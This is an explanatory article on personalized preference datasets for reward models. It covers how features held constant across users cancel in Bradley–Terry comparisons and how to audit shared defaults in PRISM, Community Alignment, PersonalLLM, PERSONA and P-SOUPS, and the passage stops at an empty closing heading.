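# What personalized preference datasets hold constant across all users, and how to detect it

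## Why a dataset cannot reveal a preference about something that never varies

A personalized preference dataset records which language model responses particular people prefer. Each record holds a prompt, two or more candidate responses, one person's choice or rating, and an identifier for that person. Developers use these records to adapt a model to individual users, and researchers use them to measure how well the adaptation works.

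Such datasets grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of fitting language models to what people like. A language model writes several responses to each prompt, and a person picks the best. Developers then train a second model, called a reward model, on these picks. It takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score, which is higher for responses that people would like more. Developers use this score in place of human judgment, either to train the chatbot towards high-scoring responses or to choose the best of several responses it writes.

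In a personalized preference dataset, the users and their choices differ, but everyone usually picks from responses that the same few models wrote to prompts from the same source, at similar lengths and in a similar style. A setting that is the same for every user is a shared default. Shared defaults matter because people can only express a preference between things that differ.

### From choices to scores

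The most common reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, and $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two responses to it. The left side is the probability that a person picks $y_1$ over $y_2$. The reward model gives response $y$ the score $r(x,y)$, and the logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 4 gives 98%. Training fits $r$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ over all the records, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ is the rejected one.

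The formula uses only the difference between the two responses' scores. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that adding the same constant to every score changes no probability, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that this also holds for any added amount that depends only on the prompt. So someone who loved both responses and someone who found both useless can leave identical records.

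A single $r(x,y)$ for everyone also cannot represent users who disagree. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes how, if one user prefers a formal response and another prefers a casual one, training on their pooled choices pulls the two responses' scores together. The result suits neither user, and adding more anonymous records does not fix this. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that with two or more types of user, no method can in general recover the ranking of responses by average reward without some information about who made each choice.

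Personalized reward models therefore include a user identifier. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, write this change as a step from $r(x,y)$ to $r(x,y,u)$, where $u$ is the user. One can train a separate reward model for each user, put the identifier in front of the prompt in a shared model, or learn a compact numerical description of each user alongside the part of the model that all users share. These methods all use the identity of the person who made each choice, but they don't change the responses that person had to choose from.

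### Where the user enters the data

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, who built a method for discovering the features that predict people's choices, split the making of a preference dataset into three stages. In the notation above, with $\ell$ for the label that records the choice:

$$\Pr(x)\;\cdot\;\Pr(y_1,y_2 \mid x)\;\cdot\;\Pr(\ell \mid x,y_1,y_2)$$

A prompt arrives, something generates responses to it, and someone labels them. In principle $u$ could enter all three factors. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, define the process in just that way: draw a user, then prompts from that user's own distribution, then responses from a distribution that may depend on the user as well as the prompt, then the label. In their main experiments, though, the synthetic raters all draw on one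 common pool of prompts and responses, and the process shrinks to

$$\Pr(x)\;\cdot\;\Pr(y_1,y_2 \mid x)\;\cdot\;\Pr(\ell \mid x,y_1,y_2,u)$$

with $u$ only in the last factor.

This is the usual arrangement, but there are exceptions. In PRISM, a dataset of 1,500 people's conversations with 21 language models, participants start the conversations themselves, and after the first turn the candidate responses come from the model they preferred in that turn. Community Alignment, introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025), mixes fixed prompts with prompts that annotators wrote. Users therefore influence the prompts in both datasets, and in PRISM they partly influence the candidate responses too. But a participant who asks her own question still gets answers from the same set of models with the same tendencies.

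### Why an equal feature cancels

Suppose that a user's liking for a response is a weighted sum of the response's features. The assumption is an old one in the statistics of choice: Columbia Public Health's *Discrete Choice Model and Analysis* gives a linear function of features as the simplest model of why people pick one option over another. Barreto and colleagues use the same form for users of language models:

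$$r_u(x,y) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Here $\phi_k$ is the amount of feature $k$ in the response and $w_{u,k}$ is how much user $u$ cares about it, with a negative weight for dislike. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores:

$$r_u(x,y_1) - r_u(x,y_2) = \sum_k w_{u,k}\,\big[\phi_k(x,y_1) - \phi_k(x,y_2)\big]$$

If both responses have the same amount of feature $k$, the bracket is zero, and $w_{u,k}$ drops out whatever its size or sign.

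In this example, each response is a pair of numbers, the first for directness and the second for religious content. User 1 has weights (1, 3), so she likes directness a little and religious content a lot. User 2 has weights (1, −3) and dislikes religious content as strongly as User 1 likes it. The table gives the probability that each user picks the first response.

| Responses on offer | User 1, weights (1, 3) | User 2, weights (1, −3) |
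|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) against (0, 0) | 73% | 73% |
| (1, 1) against (0, 1) | 73% | 73% |
| (1, 0) against (0, 1) | 12% | 98% |

In the first row, neither response has religious content, and both users lean towards the direct one. In the second row, both responses have religious content. User 1 likes both (her scores are 4 and 3) and user 2 dislikes both (−2 and −3), but the odds of choosing each response are still the same for both users. Their odds differ only in the third row. A dataset containing only the first two kinds of pair could not distinguish these users, even though they have opposite tastes in religious content.

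Collecting more comparisons of the same kind does not help. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) treats a model as identifiable if infinite, exhaustive samples from it would suffice to recover its parameters. The religious weight is not identifiable in this sense from the first two rows. A million extra comparisons would sharpen the estimate of how much each user likes directness but leave the religious weight at its starting value.

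In the linear model, each training step moves a weight in proportion to the difference in its feature, so if a feature never differs, its weight gets no correction and the estimate depends on the starting value. When Movva and colleagues fit weights for individual annotators, they start each person at the dataset-wide weight. That is sensible when each person has supplied only a few records. But if an annotator's own pairs never differed in a feature, the estimate would be the dataset-wide weight, and a believer and an atheist would both get the same one.

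Something similar seems to happen in full-sized reward models, which developers build on top of an existing language model. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, trained pairs of reward models on identical preference data, one starting from a Llama model and the other from a Gemma model. The Llama version gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma version to words about love and relationships. With about 77,000 comparisons, the gap narrowed early in training and then stopped narrowing. Reducing it substantially took roughly 100,000 comparisons or more. The experiment shows that a reward model's values can come from the underlying language model when the preference data has not determined them. It is only indirect evidence for the cancellation argument, because it varied the source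 and amount of data and not the contrast within pairs.

Zhang and colleagues come closer to a direct test. They give the example of a chatbot user who writes about struggling with a loss. Some people want an answer that affirms their faith and others want a secular one, but if the model almost never writes faith-affirming answers, no record will contain a choice between the two. The researchers kept PRISM's prompts and changed how the candidate responses were generated. When the candidates were sampled independently, even from 21 different models, models fine-tuned on the resulting choices beat their own starting point on the target values only about half the time, which is no better than chance. When one model wrote the candidates together, with an instruction to represent diverse values, the figure rose to around 70–90%.

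### How far the argument reaches

The weighted sum is a simplification, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, argue that it often fails. In their example, a good summary should be terser than good creative writing, so the type of task affects which response wins even though it is the same for both responses. Features of responses could interact in the same way. User 2 might value directness in a secular answer but find it grating in a religious one. Religious content would then influence her choices even though it never differs within a pair.

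This weakens the cancellation, but the data still doesn't reveal the missing preference. If every response in the dataset is religious, her choices show what she thinks of directness in religious answers, but she never compares a religious answer with a secular one. More generally, two reward functions that agree on every response in the dataset predict the same choices, even if they differ widely on other responses. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's remedy is a condition from causal inference called positivity, or overlap, which requires every relevant combination of features to have some chance of appearing for every kind of user. They present this condition as sufficient but not strictly necessary.

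Features that always change together cause a milder form of the same problem. If every direct answer is also religious and every indirect one secular, each choice depends on the sum of two weights, and the data can't show how much each contributes. Real correlations are rarely that strong, but weaker ones also cause problems. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar built training sets in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to varying degrees. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.9, accuracy on new examples of the same kind fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. On examples where the two features pulled in opposite directions, it fell from 64.5% to 57.8%. An ordinary test set comes from the same pipeline as the training data and has the same gaps, so a good score on it is weak reassurance.

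Ratings solve part of the problem. A rating records how much a user liked a response on its own, so if some pairs are religious on both sides and others secular on both sides, user 2's dislike of religious responses will show up as lower ratings for the religious pairs. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves a related result for reward models that also estimate uncertainty. Choices alone do not determine the level or scale of the reward, but knowing how likely each response is to clear two fixed thresholds determines both. Without ratings, *ResponseRank* (2025) notes, if people only compare poems with poems and code with code, the data give no grounds for comparing a poem's score with a program's. Ratings also fail when a feature has the same value in every response in the dataset, because a user who dislikes the feature can't be distinguished from one who rates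 everything harshly.

### Agreement, disagreement and no evidence

An analysis may find no difference between users on religious content for either of two reasons. If the dataset often paired religious answers with secular ones and most people chose the same way, the users agree, and one model can serve them all on that point. If the dataset never paired them, it can't show whether users differ. A summary of fitted weights looks the same in both cases, but the first is a reason to leave the feature alone, while the second is a reason to collect new pairs.

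Movva and colleagues call a preference measurable if it concerns a feature that differs between the candidate responses, so that choices could reveal it, and expressed if the recorded choices do reveal it. Whether a preference is measurable depends only on the first two stages of the pipeline, so one can check it before paying for any labels.

Disagreement also has to be interpreted carefully, because people are not perfectly consistent. In the first row of the table, the two users have the same odds, 73% to 27%, yet they would give different answers to any single comparison about 39% of the time. One split vote is therefore weak evidence that their preferences differ. To show that users disagree about a feature, a dataset needs many pairs in which that feature differs, and users who repeatedly lean opposite ways on it.

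Rates of disagreement also depend on how the pairs were designed. Dong and colleagues counted the comparisons in which at least one user's preference differed from the others'. The rate was 100% in P-SOUPS, a synthetic dataset built to contain opposing preferences, and 49% in a set of judgements by five human annotators on summaries of Reddit posts. Dong and colleagues reasonably conclude that personalization has little to offer where users agree. But the 49% reflects only the ways in which those summaries differed, so it doesn't estimate how alike the five annotators are in general.

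### Constants on purpose and constants by accident

Experiments depend on holding some things constant, so constancy is not a fault in itself. In the test on PRISM's prompts, Zhang and colleagues used one language model as the judge, in place of a person. It both picked the winning responses in the training data and graded the finished models. They explain that the judge had to stay fixed while the candidate responses changed, because they were testing how those responses affect learning. The same setup would be a poor way to find out whether real people liked the results, since any quirk of the judge would affect both the training data and the grades. On 120 comparisons, the judge matched human labels 85.8% of the time on one dimension of values and 78.3% on the other.

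Giving all users the same prompts can also be a control of this kind. Without it, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar explain, medical experts might ask harder questions, get more technical answers and also like technical answers better, so an analyst could not easily separate their taste from their questions. Assigning prompts at random breaks the link between taste and questions, but the analyst learns less about what each person would have asked.

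An unrecorded default also cancels out, but without these benefits. When a control is documented, readers know which question the experiment set aside and can limit their conclusions to match. Without that record, they mistake the sameness for a fact about the users. Often the record exists but is incomplete. A dataset's documentation may list 21 models and a sampling temperature (a setting for how random the output is). A reader could take this as a sign of variety, but the list doesn't show which values all 21 models' answers shared. Zhang and colleagues had to measure that themselves.

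## Listing the shared defaults of a dataset from its documentation

The first step of an audit is to make a table from the dataset's documentation, with one row for each setting of the pipeline. Eleven rows cover most datasets: the source of the prompts, their language, the filters on them, the models that wrote the responses, the system prompt (standing instructions that a model receives ahead of the user's message), the length limit, the temperature, the refusal behaviour, the interface, the labeller and the evaluation judge. Each row gets one of three entries:

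- Same for all: every user got the same setting.
- Varied at random: the setting changed from case to case, but who the user was made no difference.
- Varied by user: different users tended to get different settings.

Let $s$ be the setting and $u$ the user. The second entry means that $s$ varies but has the same distribution for every user, so $\Pr(s \mid u) = \Pr(s)$. The third means that $\Pr(s \mid u)$ differs between users. Users can be compared fairly when the setting is random, but if it depends on the user, its effect is easy to confuse with her taste, as with the medical experts and their harder questions.

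It helps to write the value next to the entry ("same for all, 512 tokens") and to note its source. If the documentation doesn't give a setting, the entry is "not stated", because later readers couldn't tell a guess based on what is usual in the field from a fact.

The entries compare settings across users, but terms cancel in the Bradley–Terry formula when they are the same for both responses in a pair. An auditor should therefore also note whether each setting differs within candidate sets. If every user chooses among responses from the same eight models, the set of models is constant across users, but choices can still reveal a preference for one model over another. If each user is instead randomly assigned a model that writes both responses in a pair, the model varies across users, but choices within those pairs can't reveal a preference between models.

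### Five datasets built in different ways

PRISM gives its users the most freedom. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 participants through Prolific, a website for paid research work. They asked each person for six conversations with language models: two about anything at all, two about something important to the person's values, and two about something controversial. For each opening prompt, the software drew four of the 21 models at random, and the participant rated each response on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". Later turns offered two responses from the model the participant had rated highest, so the choice of model was random in the first turn and depended on the participant's ratings after that.

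Kirk and colleagues instructed all 21 models to keep their answers to around 50 words. They say they set this default to stop length from influencing the ratings and to spare participants some reading.

Community Alignment is larger than PRISM and holds more constant across users. Zhang and colleagues collected 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and 66% of the comparisons are in a language other than English. Annotators began with shared prompts and then wrote their own. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct wrote all the shared prompts and all the responses. In the first turn, it generated three candidates jointly, instructed to represent diverse values, and a default response separately. In later turns, it generated all four candidates jointly. For 2,582 of the shared prompts, at least ten annotators chose from the same candidate set, so an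 analyst can compare their choices directly. PRISM rarely allows this because its participants asked their own questions.

All users in *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) are simulated. The dataset has 10,402 prompts drawn from public datasets, each with one response from each of eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Ten existing reward models scored every response, and each simulated user is a different weighting of those ten scores. The researchers wanted responses that were all good and did not differ in obvious ways such as length, so that choices would reflect taste more than quality. They consider feedback from a diverse group of people the gold standard, but impractical to collect every time someone adjusts a method.

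Castricato, Lile and colleagues (2024), in *PERSONA*, also used simulated users, but gave them biographies. They built 1,586 fictional Americans from census records and added personality scores, hobbies and political views. They then matched these personas at random with 3,868 of PRISM's opening prompts, so that a model could not learn to guess a persona's opinions from the topics that similar people tend to raise. GPT-4 answered each prompt without seeing the persona, then rewrote its answer to suit the persona. The dataset always records the rewrite as the preferred response. When a language model played the persona and chose between the two, it chose the rewrite in 96% of cases.

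Jang, Kim and colleagues (2023) decided what users would disagree about before generating any data for P-SOUPS, the dataset in *Personalized Soups*. They set up three dimensions with two opposing preferences on each. An answer could suit a schoolchild or a PhD student, be concise or leave out no background, and be friendly or unfriendly. Taking one preference from each dimension gives $2 \times 2 \times 2 = 8$ simulated users. Tulu-30B, an open model, wrote pairs of responses to 10,000 prompts. Both responses in a pair aimed at the same preference, and GPT-4 picked the one that met it better. The researchers also added a neutral and a negative response to each prompt and ranked them by rule below these positive responses, because reward models trained only on pairs of positive responses were less robust.

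### The table filled in

| Setting | PRISM | Community Alignment | PersonalLLM | PERSONA | P-SOUPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source of prompts | By user: participants wrote them | Same for the shared prompts (Llama wrote them); by user for the rest | Same: public datasets | Random: drawn from PRISM | Same: GPT4-Alpaca, a public dataset |
| Language | Same: 99% English | By user: five languages | Not stated | Same: follows PRISM | Not stated |
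| Filters on prompts | Same: none | Same for the shared prompts: a list of excluded topics | Same: at most 2,400 characters | Same: controversial questions only | Not stated for training prompts |
| Generating models | Random in turn 1 (four of 21), then by user | Same: Llama | Same: eight models | Same: GPT-4 | Same: Tulu-30B |
| System prompt or other instructions | Same: neutral, apart from length | Same: "diverse values" for joint candidates, brevity for the default | Not stated | By user: persona added for the rewrite | By user: one of six preferences |
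| Length limit | Same: about 50 words requested | Same: brevity requested for the default only; no cap stated | Same: 512 tokens | Same: rewrite must be shorter than the original | By user: concise or informative; no cap stated |
| Temperature | Same: 1.0 | Not stated | Same: 1.0 | Not stated | Not stated |
| Refusal behaviour | Follows the model | Same: Llama's own, not described | Same: the eight models' own, not described | Not stated: GPT-4's own, but the persona could affect the rewrite | Not stated: Tulu's own, but the preference could affect it |
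| Interface | Same: sliders | Same: pick one of four | None | None | None |
| Labeller | By user: the participant | By user: the annotator | By user: weights on the same ten reward models | Same: the rewrite always wins | Same: GPT-4, given one preference |
| Evaluation judge | None supplied | None supplied | By user: the same weighted scores | Same: GPT-4, given the persona | Same: GPT-4, given one preference; also 24 crowdworkers |

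"Not stated" here means that the researchers' account of how they built the dataset, in the paper or its appendix, doesn't give the setting.

Even where the entry is "by user", all users may have something in common. Community Alignment's annotators worked in five languages, but they all had to know some English because the company that supplied them screened for some proficiency, the task instructions were in English, and they had to explain their choices in English. Zhang and colleagues warn that the preferences may therefore not represent places where English isn't spoken. A row for who was allowed to take part would record this requirement, and it's worth adding for any dataset with human users.

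Datasets also inherit defaults from each other. PERSONA combines new personas with prompts from PRISM, which English-speaking crowdworkers wrote between 22 November and 22 December 2023. Kirk and colleagues note that the timing affected what people talked about, with one cluster of conversations about Christmas celebrations and another about the Israel–Palestine conflict. Community Alignment gave its annotators the same wording that PRISM used for its conversations about values. That wording suggests work, religion, family, relationships, politics and culture as topics. If it steers people towards certain questions, comparing the two datasets would not reveal the effect, because it would be present in both.

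### Where the facts are

A paper's main text usually gives the numbers of users, prompts and models, but the settings that can change how to interpret those numbers are often in an appendix.

For example, PRISM's main text gives a length limit of 50 words, but Kirk and colleagues report in an appendix that most models exceeded it and that the average response was 89 words long. Another appendix has the exact system prompt, along with hard caps of 200 or 256 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). Some participants complained that answers broke off abruptly. The length row should therefore record the requested limit, the enforced cap and the actual length of responses.

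In the main text of PERSONA, Castricato and colleagues describe the rewrite as a way to make an answer reflect the persona's values. The prompts in an appendix show that they also asked for shorter answers. In the first prompt, they tell GPT-4 that the persona "prefers short answers" and will hate a long suggestion. In the second, they require a revision with fewer tokens than the original. Both prompts use the same wording for all 1,586 personas. The preferred response is therefore meant to fit the persona better and to be shorter than the rejected one, but the difference in length has nothing to do with who the persona is.

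In Community Alignment, too, the appendix shows how the shared prompts were produced. Zhang and colleagues told Llama to avoid a list of topics that includes politics, physical health and mental health. They also give the system prompts for the responses. The instruction for the default response was to keep responses short while answering fully, but the instruction for the joint candidates included nothing about length. If annotators favoured or avoided the default, length could be part of the reason.

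Zollo and colleagues organise their appendix as a datasheet, a standard form for describing a dataset's contents and origins, so most rows are quick to fill. The appendix gives the temperature, the token cap, the names of the ten reward models and the number of prompts from each source. Of the 10,402 prompts, 8,117 (78%) come from two datasets that Anthropic released for training helpful assistants, which is less variety than the phrase "public datasets" in the table suggests.

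The next sources to check after the appendices are the dataset card (the description that accompanies a dataset online) and the code. Kirk and colleagues, for example, refer readers to a file in their code for how they formatted conversations for each model, and Jang and colleagues refer readers to a code repository for their training settings. Both sources can change after publication, so the auditor should record the date or version along with the setting.

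An auditor can check some entries against the data files. PRISM's files name the model that wrote each response, so the auditor can count how often each model appeared. The counts are slightly uneven because the software dropped any model that failed or took more than 30 seconds to answer, and did not replace it. Some participants therefore saw fewer than four responses. PersonalLLM's records include each prompt's source and all ten reward scores for each response.

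Sources sometimes disagree, even within one paper. Castricato and colleagues give 1,586 personas in most places, but their conclusion gives 1,000 for training and 568 for testing, which makes 1,568. The 568 is probably a slip for 586, because they created 200 pairs per persona and 317,200 pairs in all, which works out to 1,586 personas.

### What is usually missing

The documentation for three of the five datasets (Community Alignment, PERSONA and P-SOUPS) doesn't give a temperature. For PersonalLLM, Zollo and colleagues obtained responses through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. They give the temperature and token cap but don't mention a system prompt. There may not have been one, but without confirmation the entry is "not stated" rather than "none".

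Documentation also often omits model versions. Castricato and colleagues name their writer and judge only as "GPT-4", and so do Jang and colleagues, although OpenAI released several versions under that name. Someone who repeats the evaluation later may unknowingly use a different judge. Zollo and colleagues give this kind of drift as one reason they did not want their evaluation to depend on GPT-4.

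Researchers cannot fill some gaps in the documentation. Kirk and colleagues chose a neutral system prompt to avoid pushing the models towards any particular idea of ethical or helpful behaviour. But 12 of their 21 models ran on companies' own servers, and the researchers could not rule out that those companies added their own instructions. For these models, the system prompt row can record only what the researchers sent.

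Refusal behaviour is the least documented default. None of the candidate-generation prompts printed in the five papers includes instructions on when to decline a request. Any refusals in the data therefore stem largely from the models' earlier training, which the dataset builders did not control. An auditor can still infer that refusal behaviour was the same for all users in Community Alignment, where everyone faced the same model under the same instructions, and in PersonalLLM, where all the simulated users share one set of responses. An auditor can't infer this for PERSONA or P-SOUPS, because the generating model also received a persona or a preference, which could have changed what it declined. In every case, an auditor has to read the responses to find out how the models actually refused.

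### Which rows to check first

A full table has too many constants to investigate them all, and most will turn out to be harmless. They can be ranked by whether users could plausibly differ on the setting and whether such a difference would change the benchmark's claim. Constants that meet both criteria come first, and those that meet neither can stay in the table without further investigation.

Other datasets can help answer the first question, because one team may treat as a matter of taste what another team holds fixed. Jang and colleagues made concise versus informative answers one of their three dimensions of preference, whereas in PERSONA's prompts every user likes short answers. These can't both be right about people in general, so for length the answer to the first question is yes.

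Surveys can also show where users agree and differ. Before PRISM's participants talked to any model, they rated the importance of various qualities from 0 to 100. They largely agreed about factuality, fluency and helpfulness, with averages between 86 and 89 and standard deviations of 14 to 16. They agreed less about whether a model should align with their values, with an average of 54 and a standard deviation of 26. 332 participants also added qualities of their own. Some wanted a model that seems human, others wanted one that doesn't pretend to be human, and several complained about censorship. These are only stated preferences, and Kirk and colleagues found that they correlated weakly with the reasons people later gave for their choices. But they show that users could plausibly differ on values, tone and refusals.

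The answer to the second question depends on what the benchmark is for. PERSONA is meant to test how well language models serve people with diverse values, and given that purpose, its defaults might rank as follows.

| Default in PERSONA | Could users differ? | Would the claim change? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every rewrite must be shorter | Yes: some people want more detail | Yes: a model could score well by being brief with everyone | High |
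| GPT-4 writes, rewrites and judges | Yes: people may not choose as GPT-4 expects | Yes: success might mean pleasing GPT-4 | High |
| Only controversial questions | Yes: people also bring everyday tasks | Only if someone applies the score to everyday use | Medium |
| Only American personas | Yes | Only beyond the United States, a limit that the authors acknowledge | Medium |
| Temperature not stated | Hardly: users never see it | Little, though it makes the data harder to reproduce | Low |

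The same default can rank differently depending on how the dataset is used. Zollo and colleagues offer PersonalLLM as a challenging environment for developing algorithms, and do not claim that its simulated users behave much like real people. They compare it to ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Some of ImageNet's tasks were artificial, such as telling apart 120 breeds of dog, but progress on it still carried over to real applications. If real people's tastes fall outside anything that ten reward models can express, PersonalLLM may still show which algorithm learns fastest from few examples, but it would be much weaker evidence that the winning algorithm will satisfy actual customers. A company choosing an algorithm for its product should therefore put the labeller row near the top, while a researcher comparing two learning methods could reasonably put it lower.

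Jang and colleagues point out that they defined the preferences in advance in order to compare methods, and that real people's preferences may be different and may change over time. The three fixed dimensions are a sensible control for testing whether merged models can satisfy several known preferences at once, but they would be the first thing to check if someone claimed that the models could adapt to whatever a new user likes.

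An auditor should also rank the settings the documentation leaves out. Until there is evidence either way, the auditor should treat each one as possibly the same for all users and ask the same two questions about it. The ranking should also consider how much work it takes to find the answer. Anyone with the data can measure the language, length and refusals of the responses in an afternoon. An undocumented system prompt or temperature is harder to reconstruct from the text, and the quickest way to find out is usually to ask the people who built the dataset.

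## Checking the prompts and the filters

Dataset builders can show every user the same prompts or let users write their own. They often filter the data afterwards, usually by one rule for everyone. The choice of prompts and the choice of filter both affect how much users seem to disagree.

### Shared prompts and users' own prompts

When all users get the same prompts, differences in topic can't be mistaken for differences in taste, as they could with the medical experts. But the dataset's builder then decides the topics. Community Alignment's shared prompts leave out physical health, so someone who mostly asks chatbots about managing her diabetes can't use them to show how she likes those questions answered.

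When users write their own prompts, differences in topic can also distort comparisons between models. Kirk and colleagues give the example that if men asked more about aliens and GPT-4 were weak on that subject, men would seem to dislike GPT-4. This distortion could occur in PRISM, where a model's rank depends on the subject. Zephyr-7B, a small open model, ranked high in conversations about controversies but not in unguided ones, and Claude 2 showed the opposite pattern.

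Community Alignment has at least ten annotators for each of 2,582 prompts, but Zhang and colleagues count only one per prompt in PRISM. PRISM's participants did sometimes ask the same thing by chance. Kirk and colleagues searched for near-identical opening prompts from different people and found 273 groups, with an average of 3.77 prompts each. The groups contain about 1,030 of the 8,011 prompts, or 13%. Kirk and colleagues report 3.4%, which is the number of groups divided by the number of prompts. Many of the grouped prompts are greetings, but in one group 14 people asked whether God exists, and half of them were religious.

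In 40 cases, at least two participants rated the same response to the same prompt. Their highest and lowest ratings were on average 35 points apart on a scale of 1 to 100. When one participant got identical responses from two or more models, the average gap was only 6 points. Three people who asked whether God exists and got the answer "yes" rated it 71, 17 and 17. People seem to differ even when the question is the same, but this comparison probably exaggerates how much. Participants who got identical responses saw them side by side, which made it easy to rate them consistently, and some people give higher ratings than others.

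### What PRISM's participants talked about

Kirk and colleagues also tested whether different kinds of people start different conversations. They used a language model to turn each opening prompt into 768 numbers that represent its meaning, compressed these to 20, and ran an algorithm that groups nearby points. About 70% of the prompts fell into 22 topics, and the rest fell into none. For each topic $t$, they then fitted a regression of this form:

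$$y^t_{i,c} = \alpha^t + \text{identity}_i \cdot \beta^t + \text{type}_{i,c} \cdot \gamma^t + \varepsilon_{i,c}$$

Here $y^t_{i,c}$ is 1 if participant $i$ opened conversation $c$ with a prompt on the topic and 0 otherwise. Identity covers gender, age, birth region, ethnicity and religion. Type is one of PRISM's three kinds of conversation (unguided, values or controversy). The coefficients $\beta^t$ and $\gamma^t$ measure how much each characteristic changes the probability of the topic.

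The type of conversation strongly affected the topics people raised. Of its 44 coefficients, 37 were statistically significant at the 1% level, and climate change was the only topic it didn't affect. The instruction to discuss something controversial produced more prompts about abortion, gender and the Israel–Palestine conflict. The instruction about values produced more about relationships, job hunting and religion. Without guidance, people asked more about recipes, travel and popular culture. PRISM's participants wrote their own prompts, but they all followed the same three instructions, so the mix of topics partly reflects those instructions. Their everyday chats would probably include more prompts about recipes and fewer about abortion.

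Identity mattered less. After accounting for conversation type, 73 of 638 identity coefficients (11.4%) were significant, whereas chance alone would produce about six. Women and non-binary people asked more about gender than men did, people over 55 asked more about elections and travel than those under 25, and Americans asked about abortion more often than participants from almost every other region. But the regressions explained only 3% of the variation in topic choice on average, and at most 11%, even with conversation type included.

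These effects may be larger than they look, for two reasons. First, the share of variation explained tends to be low for any uncommon outcome, even when groups differ a lot. For example, a fifth of non-binary participants' prompts were about gender and LGBTQ+ issues, compared with 3.6% of all prompts (though that fifth is only 14 prompts). Second, demographic categories miss most of what makes people's interests different. Two women of the same age, country and religion may ask about different things, and that difference counts as noise in the regression.

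### How a prompt can reveal its author

If prompts differ between users, a reward model may not need to know who the user is. Without an identifier, the best it can do is average over the people who might have written the prompt:

$$\Pr(\ell \mid x,y_1,y_2) = \sum_u \Pr(u \mid x)\,\Pr(\ell \mid x,y_1,y_2,u)$$

This assumes that, given the prompt, the candidate responses don't depend on the user. If the builder assigns prompts at random, $\Pr(u \mid x) = \Pr(u)$ and the average covers everyone. If only one user would write a particular prompt, the average covers only her, and the model can predict her choice as well as if it had her identifier.

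In this made-up example, a nurse always prefers technical answers and a patient always prefers plain ones. Each of them sees 100 prompts, each with one technical and one plain response. In the first dataset, they see the same prompts. In the second, they write their own, and 90 of the nurse's prompts are clinical, compared with 10 of the patient's.

| Best possible accuracy | Shared prompts | Own prompts |
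|---|---|---|
| Without user identifier | 50% | 90% |
| With user identifier | 100% | 100% |

In the second dataset, a model can reach 90% accuracy by predicting the technical answer for clinical prompts and the plain answer for all others. It appears to adapt to each user but would choose wrongly whenever the nurse asked about her car. Identifiers raise accuracy by 50 points in the first dataset and only 10 in the second, even though neither person's taste has changed.

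Kobalczyk and van der Schaar measured this kind of failure on a dataset that mixed ordinary requests for help with attempts to get a harmful answer. They simulated labellers who cared about either helpfulness or harmlessness, and varied how often a labeller's objective matched the type of prompt. When the two always matched in training, the models did well on new matching examples but scored just below 55% on mismatched ones. The models received each labeller's objective as an input but did not learn to apply it to the other type of prompt. Accuracy on mismatched examples improved as the training data included more of them, and also when the researchers penalised the model for encoding the type of prompt.

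### Why models without user information score well

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) introduced PersonalRewardBench, a benchmark for personalized reward models. It draws on PRISM and on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two anonymous models' answers to their own prompts. The best of three existing personalized methods reached 61% on the Chatbot Arena part and 58% on the PRISM part. Ordinary reward models, fine-tuned on the same sources without user information, reached 68–71% and 62–64%. *P-GenRM* (2026) reports similar figures for such models, 67–71% and 63%.

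The prompts could explain some of this success. About 92% of the benchmark's PRISM data comes from conversations with several turns. Since a PRISM conversation continues with the model the participant rated highest, its history can show what kind of answer they liked. The ordinary models were also trained on the test users' earlier conversations, without identifiers, so they could have learned preferences that go with a recurring topic.

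But the ordinary models may just have learned what most people like, from far more examples than each user's own history provides. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), a different benchmark despite the similar name, reports that reward models score 70–75% on it without seeing the user's profile, because many personal criteria overlap with general ones such as clear structure and useful advice. Shared taste is probably the larger factor in PRISM too, since identity only weakly predicts its topics, but an accuracy score can't separate the two explanations.

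If a method's accuracy on a dataset doesn't drop when users are swapped, that accuracy doesn't depend on knowing the user. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) compares how well a user's choices fit her own estimated reward function with how well they fit another user's. The advantage of using her own was about 0.00 on both PRISM and Community Alignment, compared with 0.33 on synthetic data with known individual preferences. This result doesn't prove that users in the two real datasets have no individual tastes, because the method may have failed to detect them.

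*PRISM-X* (2026) describes how to make the comparison with people. In the study, 530 returning PRISM participants each talked to four models side by side. One model used the participant's own preference data, and another was trained on everyone's pooled preferences. Participants rated the conversations and guessed which models were personalized to them. Because the pooled model received the same opening prompt, its results show how personal a model can seem without being tailored to the user.

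### Removing disagreement

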